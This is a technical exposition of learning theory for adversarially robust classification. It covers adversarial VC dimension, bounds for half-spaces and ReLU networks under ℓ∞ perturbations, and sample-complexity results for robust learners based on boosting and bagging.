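The exponent would be smaller if real images occupied only a low-dimensional part of the cube, because only points in that part would count. But even in a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the VC dimension at $\gamma = 8/255$ is $16^4 = 65{,}536$, which is more than the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

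## Does the VC dimension of a network class also control its robust loss?

Ordinary ReLU networks have no Lipschitz guarantee, so to bound their robust generalisation gap we need the adversarial VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The ordinary VC dimension $v$ doesn't control it in general, because a class with $v = 1$ can have an arbitrarily large adversarial VC dimension. For ReLU networks, there seems to be no published bound in terms of $w$, $L$ and $d$, but the fairly elementary arguments below put the adversarial VC dimension between order $L^2w^2$ and order $L^2w^3$ for ℓ∞ balls when $2 \leq d \leq w$.

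### Patterns of robust errors

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, introduced the adversarial VC dimension. They replace each binary classifier $h$ with a corrupted version that has three possible outputs. If $h$ gives the same label to every point of the ball $B_r(x)$, the corrupted version outputs that label at $x$. Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol that counts as wrong whatever the true label is. The robust error of $h$ is the ordinary error of its corrupted version.

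The adversarial VC dimension is the largest $m$ for which there are labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$ such that, for every subset of them, some classifier in the class makes robust errors on exactly that subset. Without an adversary, this is the ordinary VC dimension $v$, because a classifier that is wrong about $y$ is right about $-y$, so the choice of labels makes no difference. The two dimensions can differ when there is an adversary, because a classifier can then make a robust error at $x$ under either label.

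### Half-spaces

Cullina and colleagues prove that half-spaces in $d$ dimensions have adversarial VC dimension $d + 1$, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, when the adversary can move each input within a ball of radius $r$ in any norm. Their proof scales $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$ so that $|f(x)|$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary in the adversary's norm. The half-space is robustly correct on $(x_i, y_i)$ exactly when $u_i = y_i f(x_i)$ is greater than $r$.

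The numbers $u_1, \dots, u_m$ depend linearly on the $d+1$ coefficients of $f$. If $m \geq d + 2$, there are therefore constants $c_1, \dots, c_m$, not all zero, such that $\sum c_i u_i = 0$ for every half-space. We can assume that $\sum c_i \geq 0$, negating all the constants if necessary. If some half-space were robustly correct exactly on the examples with $c_i > 0$, no term of the sum $\sum c_i(u_i - r)$ would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum would be positive. But the sum equals $-r\sum c_i$, which is at most zero. No half-space therefore produces this pattern of errors, and the adversarial VC dimension is at most $d + 1$. To reach $d+1$, we take $d+1$ points that half-spaces shatter and move them apart until every labelling can be separated with a margin above $r$.

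A stronger adversary can make the adversarial VC dimension smaller than $v$. If the adversary can change one coordinate without limit, it can make every half-space that uses that coordinate misclassify any example, so the adversarial VC dimension drops to $d$. It drops by one more for each further coordinate the adversary can change without limit.

This effect also appears with binary inputs, although the result we have is for a different loss. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) distinguish two definitions of robust error. The usual one requires the classifier to give every point in the ball the label of its centre. The second requires it to match the true label at every point, even where that label changes within the ball. They consider the second more suitable when many inputs lie close to the true boundary. *Sample Complexity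 of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that, under the second definition, the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most 2 for every class if the inputs are strings of $d$ bits and the adversary may flip up to $d-1$ of them.

### A class with VC dimension 1

Cullina and colleagues also construct a class whose adversarial VC dimension is much larger than $v$. The inputs are the points of $d$-dimensional space with integer coordinates. Each point $p$ has one classifier $h_p$, which outputs $+1$ at $p$ and $-1$ everywhere else. No classifier outputs $+1$ at two points, so the class can't shatter a pair, and $v = 1$.

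Now let the adversary change each coordinate by at most 1. Take $d$ examples, all with label $-1$, where $x_i$ has $-1$ in coordinate $i$ and 1 in all others. The adversary can make $h_p$ err on $x_i$ only by moving $x_i$ to $p$, which it can do only if $p$ and $x_i$ differ by at most 1 in every coordinate. We consider only points $p$ whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a point differs from $x_i$ by at most 1 in every coordinate except possibly coordinate $i$, where it differs by 1 if $p_i = 0$ and by 2 if $p_i = 1$. So $h_p$ makes a robust error on $x_i$ exactly when $p_i = 0$.

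In the plane, the two examples are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. With $p = (0,1)$, the adversary can move the first example to $p$ but not the second. In general, the $2^d$ choices of $p$ produce all $2^d$ patterns of errors, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least $d$.

Montasser describes a second construction, first published in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), in which the balls don't even overlap. It takes $m$ examples with label $+1$ and disjoint balls. For every subset of the examples there is one classifier, which outputs $-1$ at a single point in the ball of each example in the subset and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers use the same point. If two points belong to the same classifier, they always get the same label; otherwise they never both get $-1$. The class therefore has VC dimension at most 1, although it produces all $2^m$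 patterns of robust errors. (A variant of this class has no proper robust learner at all.)

Both constructions work because the robust loss is the same whether a classifier errs at one point in a ball or at all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, which lets a classifier fail on a fixed fraction of the perturbations. It gives a class for which the VC dimension of the robust loss is above $m$ when the classifier must be correct on every perturbation, but only 1 when the allowed fraction is large enough. According to *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022), some other natural relaxations still leave an arbitrarily large gap between the VC dimension of the class and that of its relaxed robust loss.

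### Finitely many perturbations

If each perturbation set has at most $k$ points, $v$ does control the adversarial VC dimension. Montasser credits the result to Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour. Take $m$ labelled examples. Together, their perturbation sets contain at most $mk$ points, and the labels that a classifier gives to these points determine on which examples it makes a robust error. The number of error patterns is therefore at most the number of labellings of $mk$ points, and Sauer's lemma bounds that by $(emk/v)^v$. If all $2^m$ patterns occur, then

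$$m \;\leq\; v\log_2\!\Big(\frac{emk}{v}\Big) \;=\; v\log_2(ek) + v\log_2\frac{m}{v}.$$

When $m \geq 4v$, the last term is at most $m/2$, so $m \leq 2v\log_2(ek)$. If $k \geq 2$, then $2\log_2(ek) > 4$, so the bound also holds when $m < 4v$. The adversary therefore raises the VC dimension by at most a factor of order $\log k$, as *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) also shows.

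In general, we can't remove the factor $\log k$. Montasser's construction needs only $2^{m-1}$ special points in each ball, one for every subset that contains the example. If we limit the adversary to these points and the unaltered input, then $k = 2^{m-1} + 1$. The adversarial VC dimension is then at least $m$, which is about $\log_2 k$, while $v$ is still at most 1.

Digital images have finite perturbation sets because each pixel takes one of 256 values. With $r = 8/255$, the adversary can choose among at most 17 values per pixel, so a 28 by 28 greyscale image has at most $17^{784}$ altered versions, and the bound is about $6{,}400\,v$. For a fixed radius and number of brightness levels, the bound is of order $vd$. It is therefore finite for any network class with finite VC dimension, but it grows without limit as the brightness levels get finer.

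### Do threshold networks keep their bound?

Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, claim that networks of threshold neurons have adversarial VC dimension of order at most $P\log P$, the same bound as without an adversary. Their argument builds on the usual proof, which multiplies the growth functions of all neurons. They argue that the adversary affects only the first layer because it alters only the input. Each first-layer neuron is a half-space, and half-spaces have the same adversarial and ordinary VC dimension, so they conclude that every factor in the product keeps its old bound.

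But the adversary chooses one altered input, which goes to all first-layer neurons at once, so knowing how it can affect each neuron separately is not enough to tell what it can do to the network. Suppose the only input is $x = 0$, with $r = 1$, and the second layer outputs $+1$ only if both first-layer neurons are on. In the first network, one neuron is on for $z > 0.5$ and the other for $z < -0.5$. Each neuron is on for some $z$ in $[-1, 1]$ and off for others, so both corrupted neurons output the "always wrong" symbol. However, they are never on together, so the network outputs $-1$ throughout the ball. In the second network, the first neuron is unchanged and the second is on for $z < 0.7$. Both corrupted neurons still output the same symbol, but now $z = 0.6$ turns both neurons on, and the network outputs $+1$.

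If the true label is $-1$, the adversary can cause an error in the second network but not in the first, even though the corrupted neurons and the second layer are identical in both. The robust loss is therefore not a function of the corrupted neurons' outputs, and the product of their growth functions doesn't bound the number of error patterns. The claimed order may still be correct, but this argument doesn't prove it.

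We can repair the proof, but the bound grows by a factor of about $d$. The $w$ hyperplanes of the first layer cut each ball into at most about $w^d$ pieces, and all points in a piece produce the same signals. For the later layers, each example therefore has a finite perturbation set of size $k$, where $k$ is about $w^d$. The neurons in those layers can label the signals from $m$ examples in at most about $(emw^d)^P$ ways. We must also count the ways the first layer can cut the $m$ balls, using Warren's lemma, but this adds only a term of the same order. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore of order at most $P(\log P + d\log w)$.

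Qi and Wilder leave ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks to future work because their neurons output real numbers, so the definition for binary classifiers doesn't apply to a single neuron.

### An upper bound for ReLU networks

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that Cullina and colleagues gave no method for computing the adversarial VC dimension of a neural network. They had listed this as a question for further work.

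One possible starting point is Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem from the second section. When the label depends on polynomial inequalities in the parameters, it gives a bound of roughly $P$ times the logarithm of the number of inequalities. The robust loss doesn't have this form, because it depends on whether the network misclassifies some $z$ in the ball, and $z$ isn't a parameter. Quantifier elimination can turn this condition into an equivalent one on the parameters alone, but usually with many more inequalities. James Renegar's general algorithm can raise their number to a power of order $Pd$. For a ReLU network, the number of inequalities is already exponential in $U$, so this gives a bound of order $P^2dU$.

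A polynomial bound of this kind proves that the adversarial VC dimension is finite, but it can be very loose. For half-spaces and Euclidean balls, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* uses the same approach to get a bound of order $d^3$. That bound concerns agreement with the true labelling, so it isn't directly comparable with the exact value of $d+1$ for the usual robust loss.

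For ℓ∞ balls, we can get a better bound because a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. We derive this bound below rather than taking it from a published proof.

Given an example $(x, y)$, for each choice of which neurons are on, the points of $B_r(x)$ that produce this activation pattern form a polytope, described by $U$ inequalities for the neurons and $2d$ for the sides of the cube. Within each polytope, the network's output $g$ is affine in the input $z$, so it takes its largest and smallest values at corners. An adversary that can win at some point in the ball can therefore win at a corner of one of these polytopes.

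Each corner is the solution of $d$ linear equations, which we get by turning $d$ of the $U + 2d$ inequalities into equalities. By Cramer's rule, its coordinates are ratios of determinants, and these are polynomials in the parameters. We have to check that the equations have a unique solution, that the solution satisfies the other inequalities, and which sign $g$ has there. All of this depends only on the signs of polynomials in the parameters, of degree at most $(d+1)L$. There are $2^U$ activation patterns, at most $2^{U+2d}$ ways to choose the equations for each, and about $U + 2d$ signs to check for each choice. In total, we need about

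$$s \;=\; 2^{2U+2d}\,(U+2d)$$

polynomials, and $z$ no longer appears in them. The theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum then bounds the adversarial VC dimension by about $2P\log_2(8e(d+1)Ls)$, which is of order

$$P\,(U + d).$$

Without an adversary, the same theorem gives a bound of order $PU$, so the adversary changes the bound by at most a constant factor if the network has at least as many neurons as inputs. A similar argument for Euclidean balls gives order $P(U + \log d)$. For each face of the misclassified part of each polytope, we extend the face to a full plane and test the point on that plane nearest to $x$.

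The table compares the bounds for a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 500 neurons, which has about 1.14 million parameters. The bounds omit constants and use natural logarithms.

| Setting and method | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary, region counting | $PL\log P$ | 64 million |
| ℓ∞ ball, corners of polytopes | $P(U+d)$ | 3.2 billion |
| 256 brightness levels, $r = 8/255$, finite perturbation sets | $PL\log P \cdot d\log 17$ | 140 billion |
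| General quantifier elimination | $P^2dU$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |

For a fully connected network with $d \leq w$, $P$ is of order $Lw^2$ and $U$ is about $Lw$, so the bound $P(U+d)$ is of order $L^2w^3$. For the ordinary VC dimension, region counting gave a bound of order $L^2w^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. That proof starts by fixing the $m$ inputs, which we can't do when the adversary can choose from infinitely many points around each one.

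### Robust bit extraction

For a lower bound, which is also derived here, we make the bit-extraction network from the second section robust. Its shattered points have only zeros and ones as coordinates. Any two of them are therefore at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and their balls don't overlap for $r < 1/2$. We add a layer in front of the network that rounds every coordinate:

$$\rho(z) = \max\!\Big(0,\, \frac{z - r}{1-2r}\Big) - \max\!\Big(0,\, \frac{z - 1 + r}{1-2r}\Big).$$

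This function is 0 for $z \leq r$ and 1 for $z \geq 1 - r$. If the adversary changes each coordinate of a shattered point by at most $r$, the layer restores the original zeros and ones, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

In the earlier example with five inputs, the point $(1,0,0,1,0)$ selects the second digit of the first weight. Let $r = 0.4$, and suppose the adversary changes the point to $(0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.65, 0.1)$. Every coordinate is either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, so rounding recovers the original point, and the network outputs the stored label.

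The new network can give the shattered points any labels, with each label constant throughout the point's ball. It can therefore produce every pattern of robust errors on these points, so its adversarial VC dimension is at least the number of points. Rounding uses two neurons per input, each with one weight and one bias, and each connection from an input to a later layer becomes two. If every input is in use, then $d \leq P$, and the parameter count grows by a factor of at most 6. The depth increases by one layer.

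Some ReLU architectures therefore have an adversarial VC dimension of order at least $PL\log(P/L)$, the same as the lower bound for the ordinary VC dimension. For example, the second section's network with 98 layers and a million parameters grows to about 5.5 million parameters and still shatters 138 million points. Robustness need not reduce a network's capacity, but this construction requires the input dimension to grow with the network.

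### The packing limit

A class can robustly shatter only a limited number of points from a bounded region. Robust shattering means that for every labelling, some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Any two points have different labels in some labelling, so all the points must be more than $2r$ apart. At most $\lceil 1/(2r) \rceil^d$ such points fit into the unit cube in the ℓ∞ norm, which gives 25 for the unit square with $r = 0.1$. Making the networks wider or deeper cannot raise this limit.

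The limit of 25 doesn't automatically carry over to the adversarial VC dimension, because its definition doesn't require the classifier to be robustly correct under every labelling. The labels are fixed and can all be the same, in which case two examples can be arbitrarily close together and still be classified robustly. We need each ball to contain a point outside all the others, where a classifier can make an error that affects only one example.

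In two dimensions, this is possible for any number of examples. They can be placed on the falling diagonal of the unit square, at $x_i = (t_i, 1 - t_i)$, all with the label $-1$. With $r = 0.1$, the squares around $(0.50, 0.50)$ and $(0.51, 0.49)$ overlap almost completely, but the top right corner of the first, $(0.60, 0.60)$, lies above the second square, and the top right corner of the second, $(0.61, 0.59)$, lies to the right of the first. However close together the examples are, the top right corner of each square lies outside all the others.

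A ReLU network can make use of these corners. They all lie on the line $z_1 + z_2 = 1 + 2r$, and the rest of every square lies below it. Let

$$g(z) = \varphi(z_1) - C\max(0,\; 1 + 2r - z_1 - z_2),$$

where $\varphi$ is a ReLU network with one input. To produce a robust error on a chosen set of examples, we make $\varphi$ positive at $t_i + r$ for the chosen ones and negative for the others. At the corners, the second term is zero. If an example is chosen, the adversary can therefore move it to its corner and win. If it isn't chosen, $g$ is negative at the corner and stays negative in the whole square, provided that $C$ is at least the steepest slope of $\varphi$: moving away from the corner can raise $\varphi$, but the second term falls at least as fast.

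The number of examples can be as large as the number of points that $\varphi$ can shatter. For fully connected networks, that number is at least of order $L^2w^2$, which follows from Shen and colleagues' approximation theorem. One more neuron per layer is enough to carry the second term to the output. If all $t_i$ are between $r$ and $1 - r$, the corners also lie inside the unit square, so the construction works for every radius below $1/2$. A network with more than two inputs can give the extra ones zero weight.

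On a line, packing limits the adversarial VC dimension. Suppose three examples share a label and their perturbation intervals, each of length $2r$, have centres within $2r$ of each other. The outer two intervals cover the middle one, so any error on the middle example is also an error on at least one of the other two. A shattered set in the unit interval therefore has at most about $1/r$ examples with each label, whatever the class.

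In two or more dimensions, the adversarial VC dimension of fully connected ReLU networks grows at least as fast as $L^2w^2$, even if the domain and the radius are fixed. For $d \leq w$, the upper bound is of order $L^2w^3$, which is larger by a factor of $w$. We know of no result that shows which bound is closer to the true order.

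## How many examples does robust learning of a network class need?

Robust learning takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, if the learner may output a majority vote of several classifiers. For ReLU networks of width $w$ and depth $L$, this means a sample size of order

$$\frac{L^2w^2\log(Lw) + \log(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

when some network in the class makes no robust errors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the robust error we are willing to accept and $\eta$ is the probability of failure. Two papers from August and September 2026 prove the general theorem behind this formula. The adversarial VC dimension doesn't appear in it, because the proofs only have to control the vote. They don't need robust training error to be close to robust error for every network in the class.

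### A class that defeats every proper learner

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, which Montasser wrote with Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro in 2019, constructs a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. The construction builds on a class from the previous section, in which each classifier outputs $-1$ at one weak point in the ball of each example in some subset, and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share a weak point. The construction uses $3n$ examples with label $+1$ and disjoint balls, and keeps only the classifiers that make robust errors on exactly $n$ of them.

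The data come from $2n$ of the $3n$ examples, and one classifier is robustly correct on all $2n$. A learner that has seen only $n$ examples can't determine which of the others belong to the distribution. Any classifier it outputs makes robust errors on $n$ of the $3n$ examples. Even if it avoids errors on all the examples it has seen, about half of its errors fall on examples in the distribution, so its expected robust error is at least $1/4$. Combining such classes for every $n$ gives a single class for which no sample size is enough.

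No two classifiers share a weak point, so a majority vote of any three outputs $+1$ throughout all the balls and makes no robust errors.

A fixed ReLU architecture can't fail in this way when the perturbation sets are ℓ∞ balls. Its adversarial VC dimension is finite, so robust empirical risk minimisation, which is proper, succeeds with enough examples. A vote could reduce the number of examples needed, but robust learning is possible without one.

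### The dual VC dimension

The 2019 paper also proves that a learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension by taking a vote among classifiers, whatever the perturbation sets. The number of examples it needs depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, the largest $k$ for which some $k$ classifiers in $H$ produce all $2^k$ patterns of labels as the input varies.

For half-planes, $v^* = 2$. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two labels. Three lines make at most seven regions, but three labels have eight patterns. In $d$ dimensions, half-spaces have $v^* = d$, while $v = d+1$. In general, $v^*$ is below $2^{v+1}$, and some classes reach $2^{v+1} - 1$.

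The 2019 learner uses robust empirical risk minimisation to train a classifier, called a robust minimiser, on every subset of the training examples of a certain size, of order $v$. It then combines these classifiers by boosting, which builds a vote in rounds and gives more weight to whatever the earlier voters got wrong. The aim is for the vote to be right on every perturbation of every training example. There may be infinitely many perturbations, but the learner needs to distinguish two of them only if some trained minimiser labels them differently, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of distinct cases. After enough rounds, at least $5/9$ of the voters are right in each case. A random selection of order $v^*$ voters keeps the majority right in every case.

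The final vote therefore depends on only $k$ training examples, with $k$ of order $v\,v^*$, and the other $n - k$ can serve as a test set. For a fixed choice of the $k$ examples, a vote with robust error above $\varepsilon$ gets all the others robustly right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$. There are at most $n^k$ choices, so except with probability $\eta$, the robust error is at most

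$$\frac{k\log n + \log(1/\eta)}{n-k}.$$

This gives a sample size of order $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, which can be exponential in $v$ because $v^*$ can be. The learner also has to train on the order of $n^v$ robust minimisers, far too many to be practical for any network.

### Bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes the factor $v^*$ from the sample size with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. To train one voter, the learner picks a random $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples, and finds a robust minimiser for them. It repeats this of order $v^* + \log(1/\eta)$ times and outputs the majority vote. If some member of the class makes no robust errors, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the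 vote has robust error of order at most

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\eta)}{n}.$$

The proof relies on the fact that a single minimiser fails on an example if any perturbation makes it err, whereas a vote among classifiers fails only if the same perturbation makes at least half of them err.

Suppose we fix a rule that replaces each input with one of its perturbations. A robust minimiser correctly classifies every perturbation of its training examples, so it also correctly classifies the replaced examples. The VC dimension is still at most $v$ after the replacement. Classical theory therefore bounds the share of minimisers, trained on different samples, that err on a typical new example. This bound holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks, for each input, the perturbation that misleads the largest share of minimisers.

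The learner cannot compute a vote over all possible bootstrap samples, so it takes a random selection of them. The selection has to reproduce the shares of the vote at every input at once, because the adversary picks its perturbation after the vote is fixed. This is uniform convergence with the roles exchanged, because the voters are the random sample and each input defines a function of the voter. The number of voters needed is therefore of order $v^*$, the dual VC dimension.

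Montasser also proves that fewer than $v^*$ minimisers can be too few, however large the sample. For any $v$ and any sample size, he constructs classes with VC dimension $v$ and $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$, each with a member that makes no robust errors. The learner has access to the class only through the robust minimisers it requests. If it requests at most $v^*-1$ of them, then for some class its robust error exceeds $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$. For $v = 1$, two minimisers can be too few.

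So many members fit the data that the learner is unlikely to receive the perfect one. For any $v^*-1$ classifiers that it does receive, there are two inputs such that each classifier gives both the same label. The perfect classifier labels one of them $+1$ and the other $-1$, but the learner has almost no information about which is which. The adversary can move a positive example to the input that should be $+1$, or a negative example to the one that should be $-1$, so the learner is wrong about half the time whatever labels it gives the two inputs. Combining the classifiers in some way other than a vote doesn't help.

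These classes are artificial, and the lower bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks with ℓ∞ balls. For those networks, one robust minimiser is enough if the sample is large compared with the adversarial VC dimension.

### The leave-one-out proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same sample size with a different form of bagging and a short proof. Their learner trains a robust minimiser $h_A$ on every subset $A$ of the $n$ training examples, including the empty one, and takes the majority vote of all $2^n$ classifiers.

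Hanneke and Shaeiri consider $n$ examples that some member of the class classifies robustly. For each example $i$, they train the vote on the other $n-1$ and check whether it makes a robust error on example $i$. They prove that the number $q$ of examples with such an error is at most $60v$, for any $n$ and any perturbation sets. For each of these $q$ examples, their proof fixes one perturbation $z_i$ that the vote misclassifies.

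They first show that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. There are $2^{n-1}$ subsets without example $i$, and because their vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all $2^n$ classifiers are wrong at $z_i$. This holds for each of the $q$ points, so the average classifier is wrong at $q/4$ or more of them. At least $1/16$ of the classifiers must then be wrong at $q/5$ or more points. Otherwise, even if those classifiers were wrong at all $q$ points, the average would be below

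$$\frac{1}{16}\,q + \frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{q}{5} = \frac{q}{4}.$$

The next step limits how often any one pattern of errors can occur. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ patterns of errors on the $q$ points when $q \geq v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors therefore comes from at least

$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

different subsets. But if $h_A$ is wrong at $z_i$, then $A$ can't contain example $i$, because a robust minimiser is right on every perturbation of the examples it was trained on. All these subsets must therefore leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do so. Comparing the two numbers gives

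$$2^{q/5} \;\leq\; 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

For $v = 1$ and $q = 60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It fails for every $v \geq 1$ once $q \geq 60v$.

Sauer's lemma applies with the ordinary VC dimension here because the $q$ points are the same for all classifiers. In the robust loss class, by contrast, different classifiers can err at different points of the same ball. The vote is a single classifier, so one point per ball is enough to record its failure.

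If the $n$ examples are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the one left out, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is at most $60v/n$. To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\eta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri train votes on the first $t$ examples for many values of $t$ and take the majority of those votes. They can use a random selection of the $2^t$ subsets instead of all of them, but they need on the order of $v^* + \log(n/\eta)$ minimisers for each $t$, whereas Montasser's learner needs on the order of $v^* + \log(1/\eta)$ in total.

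### When no classifier is perfect

If every member of the class makes some robust errors, simple majority voting discards too much information. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead average the votes and use a held-out part of the sample to choose the share of $+1$ votes required for the label $+1$. Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust error in the class. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the robust error of the result exceeds $R^*$ by at most

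$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v + \log(1/\eta))}{n}} + \frac{v + \log(1/\eta)}{n}\right)$$

for a constant $C$. This gives a sample size of order $(v + \log(1/\eta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, and of order $(v+\log(1/\eta))/\varepsilon$ when $R^* = 0$. Both match the lower bounds for ordinary learning, which apply here because an adversary may have no power at all. Montasser's result for this case has an additional factor of $\log^2 n$ in the sample size.

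The bound requires far fewer examples when $R^*$ is small. To come within 0.01 of a best robust error of 0.05, it requires on the order of $600\,v$ examples, compared with $10{,}000\,v$ from the formula with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### The sample size for a ReLU network

A fully connected ReLU network with $d$ at most of order $w$ has $v$ at most of order $L^2w^2\log(Lw)$. Substituting this bound for $v$ gives the formula at the start of this section. Doubling the depth or the width roughly quadruples the number of examples in the formula, as it does without an adversary. The formula doesn't depend on the radius $r$ or the type of perturbation, so the guarantee covers rotations of an image as well as small changes to its pixels.

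For the network from the previous section, with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 500 neurons, the explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives $v \leq 83$ million. The leave-one-out result then implies that about 500 billion examples are enough for an expected robust error of 1%. Without the factor of 60, this number would be 8.3 billion. For comparison, MNIST has 60,000 training images.

### How many networks vote?

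Montasser notes that $v^*$ is polynomial in $v$ for networks of threshold neurons. We derive a bound for ReLU networks by counting regions of input space.

Take $k$ networks of width $w$ and depth $L$ with the same $d$ inputs. Together, they have $kw$ neurons in each hidden layer. The net inputs of the first layer are $kw$ functions of $x$, each linear apart from a constant. Because half-spaces have dual VC dimension $d$, Sauer's lemma limits the number of sign patterns of these functions to $(ekw/d)^d$, assuming $kw \geq d$. On each region where the signs don't change, the net inputs of the second layer are again linear apart from a constant, so they divide the region into at most $(ekw/d)^d$ parts. After $L$ layers, the labels of all $k$ networks are constant on each part, and there are at most $(ekw/d)^{dL}$ parts. If the networks produce all $2^k$ patterns of labels, then

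$$k \;\leq\; dL\log_2\!\left(\frac{ekw}{d}\right), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad v^* \;\leq\; 2dL\log_2(eLw).$$

The order $dL\log(Lw)$ is also tight unless the network is enormously deeper than it is wide. With one input $x$, we can choose networks whose labels alternate at multiples of $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on, like the binary digits of $x$. As $x$ varies, the first $k$ networks produce all $2^k$ patterns of labels. A ReLU network can fold the interval repeatedly, so its labels can alternate often enough for $k$ to be of order $L\log w$. Doing the same separately for each of $d$ inputs gives order $dL\log w$.

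Width and depth therefore affect the size of the vote differently from how they affect the sample size. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of networks in the vote, while doubling the width barely changes it. For the example network, the first inequality above gives $v^* \leq 66{,}000$. The bound on $v$ comes from counting regions in a space with 1.14 million dimensions, one for each parameter, whereas the bound on $v^*$ comes from counting regions in a space with 784 dimensions.

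Since $v^*$ is polynomial in $d$, $L$ and $\log w$, the 2019 sample size was already polynomial for ReLU networks, of order $dL^3w^2/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors. The exponential improvement that both 2026 papers report applies only to classes with a very large $v^*$. The table compares the guarantees for the example network with ℓ∞ balls and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It uses explicit bounds on the dimensions but leaves out the other constants and logarithms.

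| Learner | Order of sample size | Examples | Minimisers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robust minimiser | adversarial VC dimension$\,/\varepsilon$ | 1.3 trillion | 1 |
| Boosting, 2019 | $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$ | 550 trillion | order $n^v$ |
| Bagging, 2026 | $v/\varepsilon$ | 8.3 billion | order $v^*$, here at most 66,000 |

For this network, the 2019 bound is weaker than the bound for a single robust minimiser, which uses the polytope argument from the previous section. Bagging needs about 150 times fewer examples than the single minimiser, but it also needs tens of thousands of training runs. These runs don't depend on one another, so they can all be done in parallel, unlike those in boosting.

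### A lower bound for ℓ∞ balls

The sample size $v/\varepsilon$ is optimal if it must suffice for every adversary, but learning can be easier against a particular one. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* gives the extreme example of an adversary that can turn any input into any other. Every classifier that uses both labels then has robust error 1, so only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. If one of them is perfect, a single example is enough to identify it, even if the class has infinite VC dimension.

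For ℓ∞ balls of any fixed radius below $1/4$, ReLU networks in two or more dimensions still require on the order of $L^2w^2/\varepsilon$ examples. We derive this by combining a lower bound from the 2019 paper with the approximation theorem of Shen and colleagues. The packing limit from the previous section caps the number of points that any class can robustly shatter, but it does not similarly reduce the number of examples needed.

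Suppose the points $p_i = (t_i, 1-t_i)$ lie on the falling diagonal of the unit square, and a coin toss determines the example for each. Heads gives $p_i + (r,r)$ with label $+1$, and tails gives $p_i - (r,r)$ with label $-1$. With $r = 0.1$ and $p_i = (0.5, 0.5)$, for instance, the example is at $(0.6, 0.6)$ or $(0.4, 0.4)$. The adversary can move either one to $p_i$. A learner that hasn't seen the example has to give $p_i$ some label, and that label is wrong with probability $1/2$. The 2019 paper proves that with $m$ such points, every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon$ examples, as long as the class contains a robustly correct classifier for every outcome of the coins.

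ReLU networks of the form

$$g(z) = \varphi(z_1) + C\,(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$$

meet this condition, for much the same reason as the networks that picked out corners in the previous section. Here $\varphi$ is positive at $t_i$ for heads and negative for tails, and $C$ is again at least its steepest slope. Every perturbation of a heads example has the form $p_i + (a, b)$ with $a, b \geq 0$, so the second term rises by at least as much as the first can fall, and $g$ stays positive. For tails examples, the signs are reversed.

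As before, the number of points can be of order $L^2w^2$ however close together they are, so the packing limit doesn't restrict it. The formula at the start of this section is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor for fully connected ReLU networks with $d$ between 2 and $w$, even for a single fixed radius.

This also limits how much a vote can reduce the number of examples needed. The 2019 paper leaves open whether neural network classes have a large gap between proper and improper learning. A single robust minimiser needs at most order $L^2w^3/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and every learner needs at least order $L^2w^2/\varepsilon$, so for these networks and ℓ∞ balls the gap is at most a factor of order $w$.

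### What the guarantee assumes

Both 2026 theorems assume that the learner can find an exact robust minimiser. The leave-one-out proof uses this assumption to conclude that a classifier with an error at $z_i$ was not trained on example $i$. Adversarial training only approximates robust minimisation, so the classifier it produces may have an error at $z_i$ even if it was trained on example $i$.

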